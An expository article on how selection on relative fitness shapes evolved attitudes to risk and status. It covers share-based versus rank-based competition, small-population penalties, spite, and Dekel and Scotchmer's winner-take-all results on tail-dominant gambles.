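# Selection on relative fitness and evolved preferences for status and risk-taking

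## The basic ideas of fitness, utility and risk

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they help their carriers survive and reproduce. Some of these traits are ways of making choices, such as how long to feed where predators hunt, whether to fight a rival, or whether to risk a secure living for a small chance of a much better one. Biologists and economists use mathematical models to work out which ways of choosing should spread under given conditions. In the simplest models, an individual's success depends only on what it obtains, while in others it depends on how the individual compares with its competitors, so the same wealth may bring many descendants in a poor neighborhood and none in a rich one. The same reasoning applies to athletes, fund managers, firms and computer programs when the highest-ranked stay and multiply and the rest drop out.

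### Preferences as inherited choice rules

A choice rule in these models is anything that links what an individual does to its situation, and it need not involve thought. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, points out that biologists speak of choice even in plants, some of which can either germinate this year or wait for a better one. The models require only that offspring inherit their parents' rule.

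*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example with two options. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these odds, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. If a large population starts with equal numbers of animals that always take A and animals that always take B, the A-takers outnumber the B-takers by about nine to one after ten generations. "Selection favors A" is shorthand for this kind of arithmetic. Anyone watching the population would see it pick A nearly every time, as if it wanted what A brings, and could fairly call that a preference, even though no animal has to want offspring or know the odds.

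An animal born with a taste for A can do better than one that tries both options to see which gives more young, because one lifetime is a very small sample. In the same example, an animal that tries each option once and then commits to the better result (tossing a coin if they tie) ends up with B a third of the time. It averages 14/9 offspring, against 15/9 for an animal born preferring A, and over ten generations that difference doubles the numbers of the inherited type relative to the experimenting type. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) compares an inherited taste to the scoring system of the chess computer Deep Blue. The program could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions by the pieces left on the board and their placement, and such scores can summarize information from many complete games. Food, sex and wealth would correspond to the pieces.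 This is one explanation of why people care about such things for their own sake, although they affect selection only through the descendants that follow from them.

Robson and Robalino go further and argue that utility exists physically, as neural activity that drives choice. The arguments about risk below assume only that individuals choose as if they were maximizing utility.

### Absolute and relative fitness

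Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring, or copies, that an individual or type leaves. Chance affects that number, so models generally use its average over all possible outcomes. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) takes this average for one complete life cycle, so that it covers both survival and reproduction.

Relative fitness is absolute fitness compared with that of competitors. The comparison may be by share, where one divides a type's output by the population's average, or by rank, where all that counts is how many competitors one beats. Population geneticists ordinarily compare by share, and the rule for the next generation is then short:

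new share = old share × (absolute fitness of the type ÷ average absolute fitness of the population)

When half the animals take A and half take B, they average 3/2 offspring. The A-takers' relative fitness by share is 5/3 divided by 3/2, or 10/9, so their share of the population rises from 1/2 to 5/9 in one generation. If every animal had twice as many young, the shares would be the same. This makes relative fitness convenient for tracking the makeup of a population, but Smith and colleagues point out that a model containing only relative fitness cannot show a population dwindling toward extinction.

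In this example, the same type is fittest under either kind of fitness, since the type that leaves the most offspring also gains share. The fittest type can depend on which kind is used when one individual's choice changes how many offspring its competitors leave, or when good and bad years affect types differently.

### Utility curves and the attitude to a bet

A utility function is a curve that gives the value of each outcome. An agent with one acts as if to maximize the average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. The shape of the curve determines the agent's attitude to risk. If the curve is concave, it flattens as it rises, so each further unit adds less value than the one before, and the agent is risk-averse. If it is convex, it steepens as it rises, and the agent seeks risk. If it is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral.

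An agent has 5 units of food and can toss a coin to win 4 more or lose 4. This is a fair gamble, a bet whose average gain is zero. The agent ends with either 9 units or 1, an average of 5.

| Agent | Utility of *x* units | Keeping 5 units | Average over 1 and 9 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √*x* | 2.24 | 2 | Keeps the 5 |
| Risk-neutral | *x* | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Risk-seeking | *x*² | 25 | 41 | Takes the bet |

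The utility numbers can be compared only within a row, but we can convert them back into food to compare the agents. The risk-averse agent values the bet as much as 4 units of food for certain, while the risk-seeker values it as much as about 6.4 units for certain.

A utility curve can be concave because extra units are worth less to their owner, because the owner dislikes risk, or both, and orthodox utility theory does not separate the two. Okasha retells a story from Hansson about a professional gambler who could have one copy of a book, or a coin toss for three copies or none. He took the single copy. An economist concluded that he was risk-averse, which the gambler indignantly denied, saying he had no use for a second copy. In the evolutionary models, too, the curve's shape depends mostly on what the extra units are worth.

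Bets also differ in how risky they are. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) gave the definition that economists still use. A bet becomes riskier through a mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the middle of the range of outcomes to both ends while keeping the average the same. Examples are replacing a certain 5 units with the toss for 1 or 9, or replacing that toss with one for 0 or 10. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this definition is equivalent to two others: adding noise that averages zero, and making a prospect less attractive to everyone whose utility curve is concave. Variance, the usual statistical measure of dispersion, is not equivalent to these, because some risk-averse people may prefer the higher-variance of two prospects with the same average.

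### The baseline, where only one's own payoff counts

Risk is idiosyncratic when it affects individuals independently, such as each animal's chance of meeting a predator. It is aggregate when it affects all members of a type together, as a harsh winter may. Robson and Robalino illustrate aggregate risk with a single coin flip that decides the outcome for everyone.

In a large population with independent risks, luck averages out. Suppose 10,000 animals each leave either 1 or 9 offspring, depending on their own coin toss. About half leave 9, so the type averages very nearly 5 offspring per animal and grows about as fast as a type whose members each leave exactly 5. The spread of outcomes doesn't affect growth if the average is the same. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) showed that when the environment is fixed, selection favors the type with the highest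 expected number of offspring.

Being neutral about offspring is different from being neutral about food or money. Let *r* be an individual's resources and *f*(*r*) the average number of offspring that those resources produce. The type that spreads picks the available gamble with the highest average *f*(*r*). The curve that relates resources to offspring therefore acts as a utility function, and attitudes to wealth depend on its shape. If the number of offspring rises with the square root of food, the first row of the table applies, and animals that keep their 5 units leave 2.24 young on average, against 2 for those that bet. Okasha calls such diminishing returns empirically quite plausible, and they are a common assumption in foraging models. But if an animal needs at least 8 units to breed, keeping 5 units produces no offspring, while the bet gives it an even chance of breeding.

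The baseline therefore does not predict one fixed attitude to risk, because the curve may change with the season or the food supply. Robson and Robalino show that a type that can detect a signal of the change and switch gambles accordingly outgrows any type that always takes the same gamble.

Both conditions, large numbers and independence, matter. Okasha cites an approximation by the geneticist John Gillespie in which, if risks are independent, a type's fitness is its average output minus a penalty equal to the variance of that output divided by the number of individuals in the population. The penalty is negligible among thousands but may not be in a band of ten. Even in a large population, a new choice rule begins with a single carrier. Smith and colleagues give the standard result that a slightly advantageous mutation takes hold with a probability of about twice its advantage divided by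 the variance in offspring number. A rule that makes its carriers' offspring number more variable is therefore more likely to die out before it has enough carriers for their risks to average out.

Whether individuals' risks are independent matters more. If a single coin toss decides the outcome for all the bettors in each generation, then in two typical generations they multiply once by 9 and once by 1, and so grow ninefold. The steady type multiplies by 5 both times and grows 25-fold. The bettors fall behind even though both types have the same average per generation. Models usually penalize this shared, or aggregate, risk, but not always. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, found conditions under which shared risk to fertility raises a population's growth rate at young ages and lowers it at old ages.

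### What changes when rank decides who reproduces

Now suppose success depends on rank. Ten people own 100 coins each. The richest person has ten children and the others have none. If several people tie for first place, they share the ten children equally. This is winner-take-all competition, the most extreme form of rank-based competition. If nobody bets, all ten people tie and average one child each.

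One of the ten then stakes a single coin on a fair toss. The bettor ends up with either 101 coins or 99, so the average stays at 100. But the average number of children rises from one to five, because the bettor has ten children after a win and none after a loss. If each coin added a hundredth of a child regardless of what the others owned, the average would have stayed at one. Here a person has no children with 99 coins, one with 100 and ten with 101, so the curve from wealth to offspring is steeply convex at 100 coins. The location of the steep part depends on other people's wealth. If the other nine owned 150 coins each, it would be at 150, and a one-coin bet would be useless to the bettor.

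The others lose exactly what the bettor gains, because the total remains ten. Their average drops from one child to 5/9. If children inherit the habit of betting, it will spread, because the bettor averages nine times as many children as each of the others. Once all ten people bet, each on a separate coin, they again average one child each, as they did when nobody bet. But anyone who stops alone does worse. A lone abstainer comes first only if all nine others lose, which happens once in 512 times, and so averages about 0.02 children.

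Competition for rank does not always reward gambling. In the example of ten people and their 100 coins, the rule could instead be that everyone gets an equal share of the ten children except the poorest, who has none, with a lottery to break ties for last place. With no bets, the average is again one child. A person who stakes a coin while the others don't bet gets 10/9 of a child after a win and nothing after a loss, an average of 5/9, so the bet that was worth four extra children under the first rule is a bad one under this rule. The best choice can also depend on what a rival does. If there are only two people, one with 101 coins and one with 100, and only the richer has children, the poorer might stake two coins on heads. The leader then loses first place half the time by not betting, but is certain to keep it by making the same bet.

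These are toy cases with rewards set by hand. Actual competitions have many contestants, unequal starting points and prizes that fall off more gradually, and the contestants can often choose among bets with very different distributions of outcomes. The general question is when competition for relative success favors gambling, caution or copying one's rivals.

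## When relative fitness changes attitudes to risk

Selection on relative fitness can favor either caution or gambling, depending on whether success is measured by share of total output or by rank. An individual's windfall also raises the total, so its share grows less than in proportion to its output, and variable output therefore lowers its average share. A gamble can be worth more than a certain output of the same average size when success depends on rank, because a modest increase may lift an individual past many rivals.

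### Why a windfall adds less than a shortfall takes away

The geneticist H. Allen Orr worked through the share-based case in *Absolute fitness, relative fitness, and utility* (2007). A population contains two types in proportions *p* and *q*, which add up to 1. Their absolute fitnesses are *W*₁ and *W*₂, and the relative fitness of type 1 is

*w*₁ = *W*₁ ÷ (*pW*₁ + *qW*₂)

*W*₁ appears on both sides of the division sign, so a good year for type 1 also raises the average. If *W*₂ stays fixed, the derivatives of *w*₁ with respect to *W*₁ are

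first derivative = *qW*₂ ÷ (*pW*₁ + *qW*₂)²

second derivative = −2*pqW*₂ ÷ (*pW*₁ + *qW*₂)³

The first derivative is positive and the second is negative, so extra offspring always raise relative fitness, but each one raises it by less than the last. The curve is therefore concave, like the utility curve of a risk-averse agent.

Suppose the two types are equally common and each averages 0.5 offspring, so type 1 has a relative fitness of 1. Its relative fitness rises to 1.2 if it averages 0.25 more offspring and falls to 0.67 if it averages 0.25 fewer. A coin toss between these outcomes gives it an expected relative fitness of 0.93. Type 1 would do equally well with a certain average of 0.44 offspring, so the coin toss is equivalent to losing about an eighth of its offspring.

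The penalty almost vanishes when type 1 makes up only 1% of the population. Its relative fitness is then 1.493 after the gain and 0.503 after the loss, which average 0.998. Type 1's luck hardly changes the population's average fitness, so dividing by that average leaves the curve nearly straight, and by this measure a rare type is almost risk-neutral.

Orr offered this as an easier way to reach a known result. Gillespie had derived the penalty on variable offspring numbers in the 1970s, and *Evolution in a variable environment* (Frank and Slatkin, 1990) showed that the penalty's strength depends on how common a type is.

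Rare types are nearly neutral when measured by their average share after one generation, but their share can still decline in a typical run of generations. In the example, the rare type multiplies its share by about 1.5 in a good generation and by about 0.5 in a bad one, so one of each leaves it with about three quarters of what it had. Its average share barely changes only because a few very lucky runs offset the many declines. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, warns that a type's frequency may actually change in the opposite direction from the expected change.

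### Shared luck and long-run growth

Growth over many generations depends on the geometric mean, the constant yearly multiplier that would produce the same total growth. The geometric mean is 3 for the earlier bettors who share a single coin toss and 5 for the steady type. The strategy with the highest geometric mean also has the highest average logarithm of output. Kelly betting likewise maximizes the average logarithm of a gambler's wealth.

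This rule uses absolute numbers of offspring, while Orr uses shares, but Grafen showed in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that the two approaches agree. The strategy with the highest geometric mean of absolute offspring also has the highest average of relative offspring, provided the comparison is with a population that already follows that strategy.

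A short calculation shows why. Let *r*\* be the population's output in a given year and *r* the output of some alternative. If a tiny fraction ε of the population switches to the alternative, long-run growth, measured in logarithms, changes by

ε × (average of *r*/*r*\* − 1)

If no switch in strategy can raise growth, no alternative can have an average fitness relative to the population above 1. The fastest-growing strategy is therefore also one that no individual can improve on in relative fitness.

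Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, illustrate this with a simple example. A safe option yields one offspring. A risky option yields either 4 or 0.25, with equal odds, and everyone who takes it gets the same result. A population that always plays safe doesn't grow, and neither does one that always gambles, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. But if half the population takes each option every year, average output is 2.5 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, and the population grows by 25% a generation. In that mixed population, gamblers have a relative fitness of 1.6 in good years and 0.4 in bad ones, while those who play safe have the reverse. Both average 1, so nobody gains by switching.

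Grafen explains the agreement by valuing each offspring as a share of the next generation. One offspring in a population of ten is 10% of the next generation, while a thousand offspring in a population of a million are 0.1%. An offspring therefore counts for more if it survives when others fail. Frank's approximation expresses the same idea by taking a type's average output and subtracting the covariance between its output and the population's, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A type with a lower average than its rivals can still gain share if it does well in their bad years.

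The equivalence holds only if a single type can mix its choices, for instance by having each member toss its own coin to decide whether to gamble. Grafen concedes that this assumption is untrue in general but thinks it is often reasonable. It matters a great deal in Heller and Nehama's example, because if gamblers had only gambling offspring and cautious parents only cautious ones, neither line would have a lasting advantage and the population would not settle at an even split.

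Shared risk need not make everyone equally cautious. Heller and Nehama find that if everyone must have the same attitude to risk, a population grows fastest when that attitude follows a logarithmic utility curve. If attitudes can vary, the best mixture ranges from risk-neutral individuals to ones considerably more cautious than the logarithmic curve implies. In their simulations, an even spread of attitudes between these limits achieved 99.85% of the best possible growth rate.

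The advantage of being rare does not always preserve two competing types. Frank explains that in one well-mixed population, swings in frequency eventually lead one type to replace the other (fixation). If the population instead consists of many patches, each with its own luck and competition for places, the swings average out and both types can persist. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, found that shared noise can also preserve both types in a large population where individuals copy one another one at a time. Without noise, defectors always take over in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperators can survive alongside them when payoffs fluctuate enough. Noise that changes every payoff equally has no effect, because it leaves the differences between strategies unchanged.

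### Why independent luck mostly cancels

Orr's curve uses the average output of a whole type, so the relevant variance is that of the average. Frank writes it as ρσ², where σ² is the variance of one individual's output and ρ is the correlation between two randomly chosen members of the type. If one coin toss decides every member's outcome, ρ is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the variance. If each member has its own toss, the only correlation comes from the chance of picking the same individual twice. In a population of *N*, type 1 has *Np* members, so that chance, and therefore ρ, is 1/(*Np*).

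The penalty on type 1 is approximately *p* × ρ × σ². Substituting 1/(*Np*) for ρ cancels the *p* and leaves σ²/*N*, which is Gillespie's rule.

Grafen gives an example in which variability in an individual's success makes no difference to selection. Each female divides her effort between offspring that survive only in wet years and offspring that survive only in dry ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. An even division is best. But suppose each female tosses her own coin to decide which kind of offspring gets 70% of her effort, and gives the other kind 30%. Her own success varies more, but in a very large population the females' combined effort is still divided evenly between the two kinds. Selection is therefore neutral between this type and one whose members all divide their effort evenly.

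Any individual's fitness can be expressed relative to the population average by dividing by that average. In a large population with independent risks, the average is practically constant, so dividing by it doesn't change which option is best. Relative fitness changes attitudes to risk only if the population is small, competition is local, risks are correlated, or rewards depend on rank.

### Small populations and local competition

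A single individual in a group of *N* is like a type with a frequency of 1/*N*. Orr's two examples therefore also describe one animal facing a single rival and one animal in a group of a hundred, if the others' output is steady. In the pair, a windfall greatly changes the total that the two divide. The relevant group is the one in which individuals compete for places, so the effects can be strong locally even in a species of millions. Frank applies the same reasoning to markets, where an investor with a tiny holding can ignore its effect on the total but a corporation that controls much of the market cannot.

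Population size can also decide whether a higher average makes up for more risk, as Shpak notes in reviewing Gillespie's rule in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*. Suppose a safe type always leaves one offspring, while a risky type averages 1.05 with a variance of 2. By the rule, the risky type's effective fitness is 0.95 in a population of 20 and 1.04 in a population of 200. The safe type has the advantage in populations below 40, and the risky type has it in populations above 40.

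Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, used simulations to test the effect of population size. Each agent inherited a probability of winning and gambled once in its life. Losers had no offspring. The prize was 1 divided by the probability of winning, so every strategy had the same average payoff. Without selection, the average inherited probability would have stayed at 0.5. In populations of 100, it rose to 0.69 after 950 generations, so safer gambles had spread. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference for safer gambles. When the researchers divided about 16,000 agents into groups of 128, the preference evolved again, even when half of each group migrated every generation.

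Hintze and colleagues suggest that life in groups of about 150 could help explain human risk aversion, but their own results make this a narrow explanation. The preference for safety faded when agents received a guaranteed payoff in addition to the gamble or gambled many times. The mechanism could apply to a rare event that decides most of a person's reproduction, such as a contest for a mate, but it gives little reason to expect caution about everyday bets. The simulated selection effect was also only about half as strong as Gillespie's formula predicts.

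### When harming a rival helps

In a small group, an individual can increase its share of the offspring by reducing the number others leave, even if it leaves fewer itself. Biologists call such behavior spite. Suppose three animals would each leave 10 offspring, but one gives up one of its own to destroy four of a rival's. The totals become 9, 6 and 10, and the attacker's share rises from 33.3% to 36%. The bystander's share rises more, to 40%, but if the other two animals belong to the same non-attacking type, their combined share falls from 66.7% to 64%. In a population of 100, the same attack would reduce the attacker's share from 1% to about 0.9%.

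When everyone starts with equal output, spite pays if

harm to the rival > (*N* − 1) × cost to the attacker

W. D. Hamilton had reached the same kind of result in 1970 using relatedness. Hamilton's rule holds that a costly act spreads when its effect on the recipient, multiplied by the recipient's relatedness to the actor, exceeds the cost. Relatedness here means genetic similarity compared with the population average. That average includes the actor, so a randomly chosen other individual is slightly less similar to the actor than average, with a relatedness of −1/(*N* − 1). Harm is a negative effect, so multiplying it by this negative relatedness gives a positive number, which can exceed the cost when *N* is small.

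*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) brought this idea into game theory. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. The standard definition assumed an infinite population. In a finite one, a lone deviant succeeds by doing better than the average of the others, so it can gain by raising its own payoff or by lowering theirs. Schaffer found that stable strategies become more spiteful as the population shrinks.

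The argument also applies to firms. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer disputes Milton Friedman's suggestion that surviving firms can be described as profit maximizers. A firm with market power may sacrifice some profit and still outlast its competitors if doing so costs them more. For example, it might produce so much that the price falls for everyone. A small firm that cannot affect the price cannot do this.

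### Steep and flat stretches when rank counts

Now suppose success depends on rank. Rivals' outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and an individual's number of offspring is proportional to the fraction of rivals it beats. An individual with an output of 90 beats 16% of them. If it takes a coin toss to gain or lose 10, it ends up either at 100, where it beats 50%, or at 80, where it beats 2%, for an average of 26%. An individual at 110 beats 84%, and the same toss reduces this to an average of 74%. The number of offspring is a convex function of output below 100, where each extra unit of output beats more rivals than the last, and a concave function above it.

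The contrast is sharper if only the top tenth reproduce, which puts the threshold in this population at about 113. An individual at 105 will have no offspring if it declines the toss, but has an even chance of reproducing if it accepts. One at 115 already qualifies and would risk losing its place by accepting the same toss. Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer studied the extreme case in which only the winner reproduces.

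Unlike the penalty on variable shares, these incentives persist in large populations with independent risks. Individuals' luck averages out, but the relationship between output and offspring remains nonlinear. The calculations assume that rivals' outputs stay fixed. If many rivals start to gamble, the bell curve widens and the cutoff moves, which changes the value of each bet.

The table gives the predicted attitude to a fair gamble. The gamble is over numbers of offspring in share-based competition, and over the output that determines rank in rank-based competition.

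| Condition | Predicted attitude |
|---|---|
| Shares, large population, independent risks | Nearly neutral |
| Shares, risk common to a whole type | Averse, though a type may do best by having some members gamble |
| Shares, small population or local competition | Averse, with a penalty of about σ²/*N* when risks are independent |
| Rank, with success proportional to the fraction of rivals beaten and outputs on a bell curve | Seeking below the middle, averse above it |
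| Rank, with rewards only above a cutoff | Seeking below the cutoff if the gamble can reach it, averse above it if a loss would cross it |

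## Which gambles spread when only the winner reproduces

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, used a model of inherited gambles to test whether winner-take-all competition breeds risk-takers. Economists have long expected that it does, because in a patent race, or where one male fathers nearly all the young, second place is worth no more than last, so caution seems to protect nothing. The model showed that when contests are small, a safe choice can drive out a risky one with the same average. In large contests, selection favors the gamble with the best odds of an extremely high outcome, which need not be the most variable one.

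### Contests in small groups

Each member of an infinite population inherits one gamble from a fixed list. Every generation, the members form random groups of *m*, and their gambles have independent outcomes. The member with the highest outcome in each group leaves *m* offspring, which all inherit its gamble, and the rest leave none. Ties are broken at random. The share of the next generation with a given gamble is therefore the fraction of groups won by members with that gamble.

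If *k* of a group's *m* members carry a gamble, their fair share of the wins is *k*/*m*. Dekel and Scotchmer call a gamble favored if its carriers win more often than that in every possible mixed group. A favored gamble's share of the population grows every generation until it takes over, however small it was at the start.

Three gambles that all average 1 show how this works:

| Gamble | Outcomes | Variance |
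|---|---|---|
| F | 1.5 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| G | 1 for certain | 0 |
| H | 2.5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0.25 | 1.125 |

F and H are both mean-preserving spreads of G, so every risk-averse agent would prefer G to either of them. In pairwise contests, F beats G two times in three, as the common belief predicts. But G also beats H two times in three, because H usually yields only 0.25. Most of H's average comes from one large win, and beating a rival by 1.5 produces no more offspring than beating it by 0.5.

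H beats F five times in nine. It wins whenever it yields 2.5, which happens a third of the time, and when it yields 0.25 and F yields nothing, which happens two times in nine. No utility function can reproduce this circular order, because F would need a higher average utility than G, G a higher one than H, and H a higher one than F.

Dekel and Scotchmer note that all three types do equally well in a population of 3/7 F, 3/7 H and 1/7 G, but they did not check whether a population would stay near that mixture. Boone and Piliouras (2019) explain in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that in rock-paper-scissors games of this kind, a population that changes continuously cycles forever. With separate generations, the cycles slowly widen. Each type's share is multiplied by a growth factor every generation. The three factors, weighted 3:3:1 like the mixture, average exactly 1, so their weighted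 geometric mean is below 1 whenever they differ, which pushes the population away from the balanced mixture. In a finite population, one type would eventually die out by chance, and the final winner would depend on which type died out first. For example, H would replace F if G disappeared first, but G would replace H if F did.

Paired contests can produce such circles, but how often they do depends on the list of gambles. In the 1960s, the statistician Bradley Efron found four six-sided dice that form a circle, in which each die beats the next with probability 2/3 and the last beats the first. Polymath (2022), an open online collaboration, studied dice with *n* sides in *The Probability That a Random Triple of Dice Is Transitive*. The sides were numbered at random from 1 to *n*, but always with the same average. For large *n*, about a quarter of all triples form a circle, which is the highest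 rate possible for dice drawn at random. But Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* that circles almost never occur if the numbers on the faces come from nearly any continuous distribution that isn't uniform.

### How the number of competitors changes the result

G beats H in pairs but loses to it in large groups. A single H player in a group of *m* that otherwise takes G wins if it draws 2.5. Its chance of winning is therefore 1/3 at any group size, while its fair share, 1/*m*, shrinks as the group grows. A single G player among H players wins only if all the others draw 0.25, which has probability (2/3)ᵐ⁻¹.

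| Group size | Fair share | Lone H wins | Lone G wins | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% | G takes over |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 44.4% | G takes over |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 29.6% | Both persist |
| 5 | 20% | 33.3% | 19.8% | H takes over |
| 10 | 10% | 33.3% | 2.6% | H takes over |

In groups of three, a lone H player gets exactly its fair share, but two H players together win only five times in nine, when their fair share is six in nine. In groups of four, each type does better than average when it is rare. To find where the population settles, let *x* be the share of H players. H wins a group if anyone draws 2.5, or if every member is an H player and they all draw 0.25, so

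new share of H = 1 − (1 − *x*/3)ᵐ + (2*x*/3)ᵐ

With *m* = 4, H's share stops changing at about 72%. In groups of five or more, H is favored. When only a few G players remain, they lose only about 1% of their share each generation in groups of five, but about three quarters of it in groups of ten. H also beats F at every group size, so the circle no longer holds in groups of five or more, and H displaces both F and G.

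The same comparison gives the rule of thumb that a gamble with probability *p* of beating a guaranteed payoff can enter a population of cautious players once *m* exceeds 1/*p*. A gamble that succeeds one time in a thousand therefore needs contests with more than a thousand entrants. Dekel and Scotchmer make the related point that, for any group size, some gambles are so unlikely to succeed that the safe option defeats them.

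Here the population is infinite, and the safe option wins small contests because a modest outcome is usually enough to come first. The simulations by Hintze and colleagues favored caution for a different reason, a penalty on variable offspring numbers. The two mechanisms can favor opposite choices. In groups of 128, those simulations favored caution, but a winner-take-all contest could let a gamble spread even if it beats the safe payoff only one time in a hundred.

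Letting only one member in *m* reproduce resembles letting the top 1/*m* of a population do so. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, simulated animals that took either a certain 10 or a gamble averaging 10, with only a top-ranked fraction reproducing. When the gamble paid 5 or 15 with equal odds, it spread if fewer than half the animals reproduced, and caution spread if more than half did. They then tried a gamble with the same average and variance that paid 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise. With the top 20% reproducing, this gamble nearly always lost to the certain 10. If half the population takes it, only 5% of all animals receive 25. They fill a quarter of the breeding places, and cautious animals fill the rest. By the same arithmetic, the gamble would gain ground if fewer than 10% reproduced.

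Models of other settings give some support to the idea that tougher competition favors risk. In simulations from *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), laboratories that pursued risky research had more variable success, so they filled the very top places. Risk-taking spread more often when selection favored top performers more strongly. However, the paper calls it premature to conclude that competition in real academic life encourages risky science.

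In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) let up to 1,000 inherited ways of valuing gambles compete, and the winners were risk-seeking. This result is weak evidence about winner-take-all contests, because individuals reproduced in proportion to what they earned and the winning types succeeded by more reliably picking the option with the higher average. The tendency for winners to be more risk-seeking when more types competed was also statistically weak (*p* = 0.40, from eight data points).

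### Better odds of extreme success

Dekel and Scotchmer's main result for large groups concerns tail dominance. One gamble tail-dominates another if there is some level that it is more likely to exceed, and no higher level that it is less likely to exceed. If both gambles have finitely many outcomes, the dominant one is more likely to produce the highest outcome that either can produce. If they are equally likely to produce it, the next highest outcome is compared, and so on. H tail-dominates both F and G, and F tail-dominates G.

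If one gamble on the list tail-dominates all the others, selection favors it in every group above a certain size, so it takes over. In a large group, someone almost always does extremely well. Among 20 H players, for example, the chance that nobody draws 2.5 is about 0.03%. Only the upper range of outcomes therefore decides who wins. How badly a gamble fails hardly matters, because the players who fail would have lost anyway.

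A mean-preserving spread always tail-dominates the gamble it came from, so the common belief holds for these pairs in large enough groups. It can fail when neither gamble is a spread of the other. Suppose a coin toss pays 2 or 0, while a long shot pays 3 one time in a hundred and about 0.98 otherwise. Both average 1, but the coin toss has about 25 times the variance. The coin toss takes over in groups of ten, where 2 is usually enough to win, but the long shot takes over in groups of 1,000 because a player who gets 3 beats everyone who gets 2, however many there are.

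Tail dominance also does not depend on average payoff. A gamble that pays 2 one time in ten and nothing otherwise averages 0.2, yet it tail-dominates a certain payoff of 1. Players who take this gamble can enter a population of cautious players when groups have more than ten members, and they replace the cautious players entirely in groups of 35 or more. The population's average payoff then falls by 80%, although its size stays the same.

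An agent that always chose the tail-dominant gamble from a finite list would act as if the highest outcome were worth vastly more than the second highest, the second vastly more than the third, and so on. This is an extreme kind of convex utility, and it can make preferences change abruptly. Dekel and Scotchmer give the example of a gamble that pays 0 half the time and 1 nearly all the rest of the time, with a 1/*n* chance of slightly more than 1. However small that chance is, the gamble tail-dominates a certain 1, but without it the certain 1 is the better option. The gamble can enter a population of cautious players only if groups are large enough, and the required size grows with *n*. When *n* is 1,000, groups must have more than 501 players.

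The ranking may also be incomplete if outcomes have no upper limit. Which of two gambles is more likely to exceed a given level can then keep switching as the level rises, so neither tail-dominates the other. Dekel and Scotchmer leave open what selection would favor in that case.

### One contest for the whole population

In Dekel and Scotchmer's second model, all *n* members of a population enter one winner-take-all contest instead of many small ones, and the winner produces the entire next generation. Without mutation, everyone would carry the same gamble after one round, so the model adds a small chance that each offspring mutates to the other gamble. If mutations are rare, the population nearly always consists of one type, and it changes type only when a mutant appears and wins. Selection favors a gamble in this model if the population plays it nearly all the time.

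The results on risk-taking are weaker for a single large contest than for many groups. Take a gamble that pays 1 or 2 with equal odds and another that pays 0 or 2 with equal odds. They differ only in the lower outcome, which is better in the first gamble. In the model with many groups, the first gamble takes over whatever the group size. In a single large contest, it has almost no advantage, because about half the players draw 2 and a lottery among them picks the winner. The better gamble helps only if nobody draws 2. With rare mutations, a population of two plays it 62.5% of the time, but a population of ten plays it only 50.2% of the time.

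Tied contests are just as common when large groups compete separately, but the lotteries cancel out across many groups. The few groups in which nobody draws 2 give the better gamble a small gain each generation, and these gains accumulate. In a single contest, one lucky mutant can replace the whole population and erase whatever its rivals had gained. Dekel and Scotchmer argue that this, rather than mutation or the finite population, explains the difference between their two models.

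A stronger condition restores the result. One gamble strongly tail-dominates another if it has some chance of exceeding the other's best possible outcome. With enough players taking the first gamble, at least one almost certainly does so, and no lottery is needed. H satisfies this condition against G. In a population of ten, a lone H mutant takes over from G players with probability 1/3, while a lone G mutant takes over from H players only if all nine draw 0.25, which has probability 0.026. The population therefore plays H about 93% of the time, or 99.9% with 20 members. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that this share approaches 100% as the population grows, provided mutations become rare enough.

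Contests within small groups seem more realistic than a single contest across the whole population. None of the species that Dekel and Scotchmer review has one male fathering the whole next generation, but many have dominance hierarchies within groups. Even among elephant seals, the clearest case they give, 8.8% of the males in one sample bred during their lifetimes. Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that such contests might help explain risk-taking in men, but call their evidence indirect at best.

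### Assumptions behind the result

The list of gambles never changes, and players cannot switch gambles in response to what their rivals do, as competitors who choose their own risks can. Dekel and Scotchmer interpret the surviving gamble as a preference by assuming that selection works separately on each list of options that a species meets often enough. This assumption is demanding for animals that constantly face new choices. An animal with one general attitude to risk would have to apply it to every choice, including those where that attitude does badly.

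Offspring also copy the winner's gamble exactly, with no contribution from a second parent. Each individual gambles once in its life. Kolodny and Stern found that the advantage of either strategy shrank as their animals made more choices, because a gambler's total came closer to its average. This kind of selection therefore acts mainly on rare, decisive choices, as does the penalty on variable offspring numbers.

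H's takeover also depends on each H player drawing independently. If a single draw decided the outcome for all the H players in a group, they would win a third of mixed groups no matter how many of them there were, and in large groups the population would settle at about one third H and two thirds G. H takes over in the original model because each additional H player gives the type another chance to draw 2.5.

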